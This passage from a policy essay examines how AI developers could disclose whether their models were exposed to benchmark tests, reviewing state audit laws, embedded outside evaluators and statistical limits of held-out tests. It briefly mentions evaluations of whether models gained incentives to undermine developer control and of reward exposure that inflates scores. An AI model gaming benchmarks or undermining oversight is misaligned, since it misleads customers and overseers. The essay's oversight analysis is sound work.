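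That statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about its models. The act also requires the statement to contain all the information the agency asks for, which might allow the agency to add a question about exposure. Companies could argue that the agency can ask only for the items the act lists. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is less than 0.1%.

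A large buyer such as a bank or government department could make exposure statements a condition of its contracts without any new law, and a false entry would then be a breach. Its staff could also test the model on their own unpublished work, which would be closer to their needs than any benchmark. But only that buyer would see the statement unless several buyers agreed on one form and insisted that companies publish the completed form. Small customers lack this leverage, so they would benefit only if the statements were published.

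### What each kind of check can find

| Check | Training exposure | Selection exposure | Reward exposure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test for overlap | Text that the model can recite; misses small or reworded overlaps | Nothing | Very little | Running the model many times |
| Private held-out test | A lower score than on the public test, without the cause | The same | The same, unless both tests have the same weakness in marking | Writing new tasks and replacing them as they leak |
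| Signed statement with penalties | Nothing directly, but lying becomes riskier | The same | The same | Investigations and lawsuits |
| Auditor with access to training logs | Overlap found by the auditor's own search | The number of versions scored | The tasks and graders that earned reward | Skilled staff, time and security measures |

Outside researchers can run overlap tests on any model they can query, but the tests make too many mistakes to settle a dispute. Suppose one statement in ten falsely denies exposure, and a test catches 80% of the false statements while wrongly flagging 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 statements, it flags 80 false ones and 45 true ones, so more than a third of the flags are wrong. The three detectors that Zarzecki and colleagues tried did worse than this and were right only 60% of the time. A flag is therefore a good reason to inspect a developer's data,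 but a fine would need stronger evidence.

A held-out test is one that the developer cannot see until the model is finished. Comparing its score with the score on a similar public test gives the combined effect of all three kinds of exposure, and nobody has to see the developer's data. In ARC Prize's tests, o3 solved 82.8% of 400 public puzzles and 75.7% of 100 unpublished ones, a gap of 7.1 points. With so few unpublished puzzles, the standard error of that gap is 4.7 points. A gap of 7.1 points or more in either direction would appear by chance about one time in eight. The unpublished puzzles may also have been slightly harder.

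Detecting a small gap takes many more tasks. If a model solves a share p of the tasks, and a tester wants an 80% chance of finding a gap of g with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the public and private tests each need about this many:

tasks ≈ 2p(1 − p) × (2.486/g)²

At a success rate of 60%, reliably detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 300 tasks in each test, and detecting a gap of 5 points takes nearly 1,200. FrontierMath has too few problems to detect gaps this small. At a success rate of 25%, comparing the 50 problems whose solutions Epoch AI withheld with OpenAI's other 250 would reliably reveal only a gap of about 17 points or more.

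Private tasks also become less secret with use, because testing a company's model usually means sending the tasks to the company's computers. OpenAI says that when outside groups tested GPT-5, it offered "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it would not store what they sent. This is a sensible precaution, but the testers have to trust OpenAI to follow it. Owners of private tests therefore need to keep writing new tasks and make sure they are as hard as the old ones.

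A penalty for false statements doesn't help uncover them, and its deterrent effect depends on its size and the chance of discovery. If a false entry brings in $20 million of extra sales and investigators uncover one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make lying unprofitable on average. Illinois caps its penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Public embarrassment may deter a company more than fines of that size.

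Honest mistakes need different treatment from deliberate false statements. Anthropic wrongly described which ARC puzzles it had trained on, then corrected the error at the front of its system card. Illinois exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A law on exposure statements could adopt the same exemption, which would also encourage companies to correct their statements.

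Employees are the people most likely to expose a false count of versions, since outsiders cannot see how many a company scored. Illinois forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who report violations of the act. But the act defines them as staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who knows that the company scored 27 versions might not qualify.

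An auditor with access to the company's records could check all seven entries. The auditor would search the training data using their own method, count the evaluation runs on the benchmark, and compare the graders used in training with the benchmark's marking program. Checking every score would take too long, but a sample can work well. Suppose a company publishes 20 scores and the auditor picks five at random. If four of the statements are false, the auditor has a 72% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance is 25%. Auditors should therefore always include the headline scores, where a false entry would benefit the company most.

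Auditors can check only the records a company has kept. Illinois requires developers to keep unredacted audit reports and any information they redact from published documents, but not their evaluation logs. Any rule on exposure statements would also need to make developers keep those logs, or a company could delete them before an audit.

### The audit laws of 2026

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the Illinois act as the only American AI law that requires an outside audit. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

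That access might well extend to training records, but the audit covers only whether the company follows the act's rules on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. A company's SWE-bench score is normally outside the audit, even if it is misleading.

Auditors could investigate reward exposure by one indirect route, because the rules they audit include the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company reports that its model failed a test of dangerous laboratory knowledge but does not mention that it had rewarded the model for refusing those questions. An auditor checking whether the report was misleading would have good reason to ask for the reward records. This route applies only when the score is evidence about catastrophic risk.

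The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report, and send that version to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. According to DLA Piper, no state body has an explicit right to the full report. So if an auditor found that training had exposed a model to a test, the developer could try to redact the finding as a trade secret, as long as it described what it had removed and why.

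California instead set rules for auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria and application requirements for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must list the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, so an auditor that always checked for exposure could say so in its application. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework.

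SB 813 gives companies one reason to hire an auditor. If somebody sues a developer over harm that its model caused, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That would encourage safety audits, but it would seldom encourage audits of the scores a company uses to sell software tools, unless a customer sued over harm that followed from relying on such a score.

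The second law makes auditors more accountable. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only auditors on a state register may offer or conduct the audits the law covers. They must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the public can report their misconduct. These rules would make an auditor's signature on an exposure statement more trustworthy, but they do not require any audit to cover exposure.

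Federal law could change what developers must do in Illinois. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from two members of Congress, also deals with independent audits. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a federal law that its agency accepts as equivalent or stricter. But "equivalent" refers to catastrophic risk and incident reporting, so a federal law could qualify without covering benchmark scores.

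### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies have promised more access to their records than the laws require. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month President Trump presented a voluntary accord at the White House that encouraged AI companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC report, notes that these promises did not specify who would pay, how much access evaluators would get or to whom they would report.

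In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The article does not list training data among these exclusions, so METR might be able to search it for test questions. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publicly object to redactions.

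Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish its review. The review relates more directly to exposure, because it covers evidence that Anthropic has already published. If that evidence includes scores on tests of biological knowledge, a reviewer would want to know whether the model had seen the questions.

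OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as offering access to model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each evaluation needs. The assessors will examine how the models behave and how well the safeguards work, but their tasks don't include checking the scores in OpenAI's announcements.

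Some of the work nevertheless resembles a check of exposure. Apollo will assess whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to undermine the company's control, which is a question about reward. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would cover selection by including information on how test results influence decisions to release a model. Both could show whether outsiders can answer such questions from a company's records, and how long it takes. Apollo is sending six people for four months. A spot check of five scores should need far less work, but Apollo's staffing suggests that even a narrow investigation inside an AI company takes a lot of staff time.

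thezvi argues that these short pilots fall well short of Altman's pledge, since the assessors have no access to the company's internal messages and can speak only to certain staff. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said much the same. Two of them believe that they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, an auditor of exposure needs staff who will explain what a log means, and fewer will do so if they fear for their jobs.

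The evaluators' independence from the companies is also uncertain. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Illinois's ban on financial interests might exclude Accenture from the state's compulsory audits, depending on how a court interpreted the ban.

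| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | Access to training records | Does it cover exposure of published scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if large, from 2028 | Whatever the audit reasonably requires | Only if the score supports a claim about catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 | No | By agreement with the auditor | Only if the auditor chooses to include it |
| California AB 1405 | No; auditors must register from 2029 | Not part of the published summary | No |
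| METR at Anthropic | No | Similar to that of risk staff, except model architecture and customer data | Possible, but its subject is risk |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | No | Selected data and records | Partly, for tests of behaviour |
| White House accord | No | Left to the companies | Not among its reported terms |

### Objections to a compulsory statement

Developers have reason to worry about trade secrets. NDTV reports that redactions have been disputed because information a company considers valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to its model's risks. Companies protect even general facts about their data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* found that OpenAI had described some of the ways it obtained data but left the exact methods unclear.

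A percentage or a count reveals little that a company would want to keep secret. If even the number is sensitive, the company could show it to an auditor and publish a range, such as "under 5%". It would have to state that it had withheld the exact figure, as Illinois already requires for redactions. This works less well for disclosures about the training reward. An auditor could confirm that the reward used the benchmark's own grader, but readers could not judge the effect without some description of the training, which is what the company most wants to protect.

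The expense would fall more heavily on small companies. A large company could build one searchable index of its training data and check every new benchmark against it, while a small one might have to pay an outside firm to check. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as the Illinois General Assembly did by limiting its audits to companies with revenue above $500 million. But some small companies build on other firms' models and advertise impressive scores, and their customers need the information just as much. A fair compromise would require the full search only from large companies and let small ones write "unknown, not checked", which takes a minute.

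Outside evaluation also needs a viable business model, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC. Companies may favour lenient auditors if they pay for the audits themselves, and the state would have to find the staff if it paid instead. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, as saying that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Krell is an outside commentator and has a broad safety audit in mind. Six people could probably check the exposure of a few headline scores, but there are many companies, and each releases several models a year.

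Critics could also say that the numbers would look more exact than they are. Alder-3's statement gives training exposure as 18%, based on a search that cannot find paraphrases. If paraphrased copies added another 18%, the worst-case success rate on the remaining tasks would fall from 78% to 72%. Climate modellers avoid this problem because they list their targets without estimating how many they have forgotten. A developer could accurately write "at least 18%" and name the method. Journalists and buyers would probably still repeat the number without the method, and nobody can yet supply a reliable upper limit. Even so, "at least 18%" is less misleading than a score of 82% alone, which readers will take to mean there was no exposure.

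The form could also help cheats. If developers are known to search for matching 50-character passages, a dishonest company can reword the test questions before training on them and truthfully report no matches. An honest company would report 18% matches and look worse. Auditors could reduce this advantage by using unannounced search methods and by reading purchase records and the instructions staff gave for writing training tasks. This would catch a company that planned the rewording in writing, but probably not one that bought reworded questions from a supplier without asking where they came from, unless the auditor could also inspect the supplier.

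A developer's honesty might also help its rivals by showing them how to exploit a weakness in a benchmark's grader. The developer could instead report the details privately to the benchmark's owner and publish only that it had found a fault, as security researchers often do with software. Everyone's scores would remain doubtful until the owner fixed the fault, as they would have been without the disclosure.

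The last objection, that good held-out tests make disclosure unnecessary, is largely right where such tests exist. A customer who knows that Alder-3 solved 61% of new repair tasks has little reason to care how it reached 82% on old ones. Money spent on new private tests may often help customers more than money spent on auditing exposure to old tests. But most benchmarks have no private counterpart, and the private tests that exist are usually too small to reveal a moderate gap between public and private scores. Until that changes, companies will keep advertising scores on public tests.

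Held-out tests also need some disclosure. Readers may believe that a test is secret when the developer has most of the problems, as happened with FrontierMath, and repeated submissions weaken even a private test. A rule could excuse developers from searching their training data if an outside owner wrote the tasks after training ended and ran the test itself. The developer would still have to report how many model versions it had submitted, and the owner would have to state who had paid for the tasks and who had seen them.
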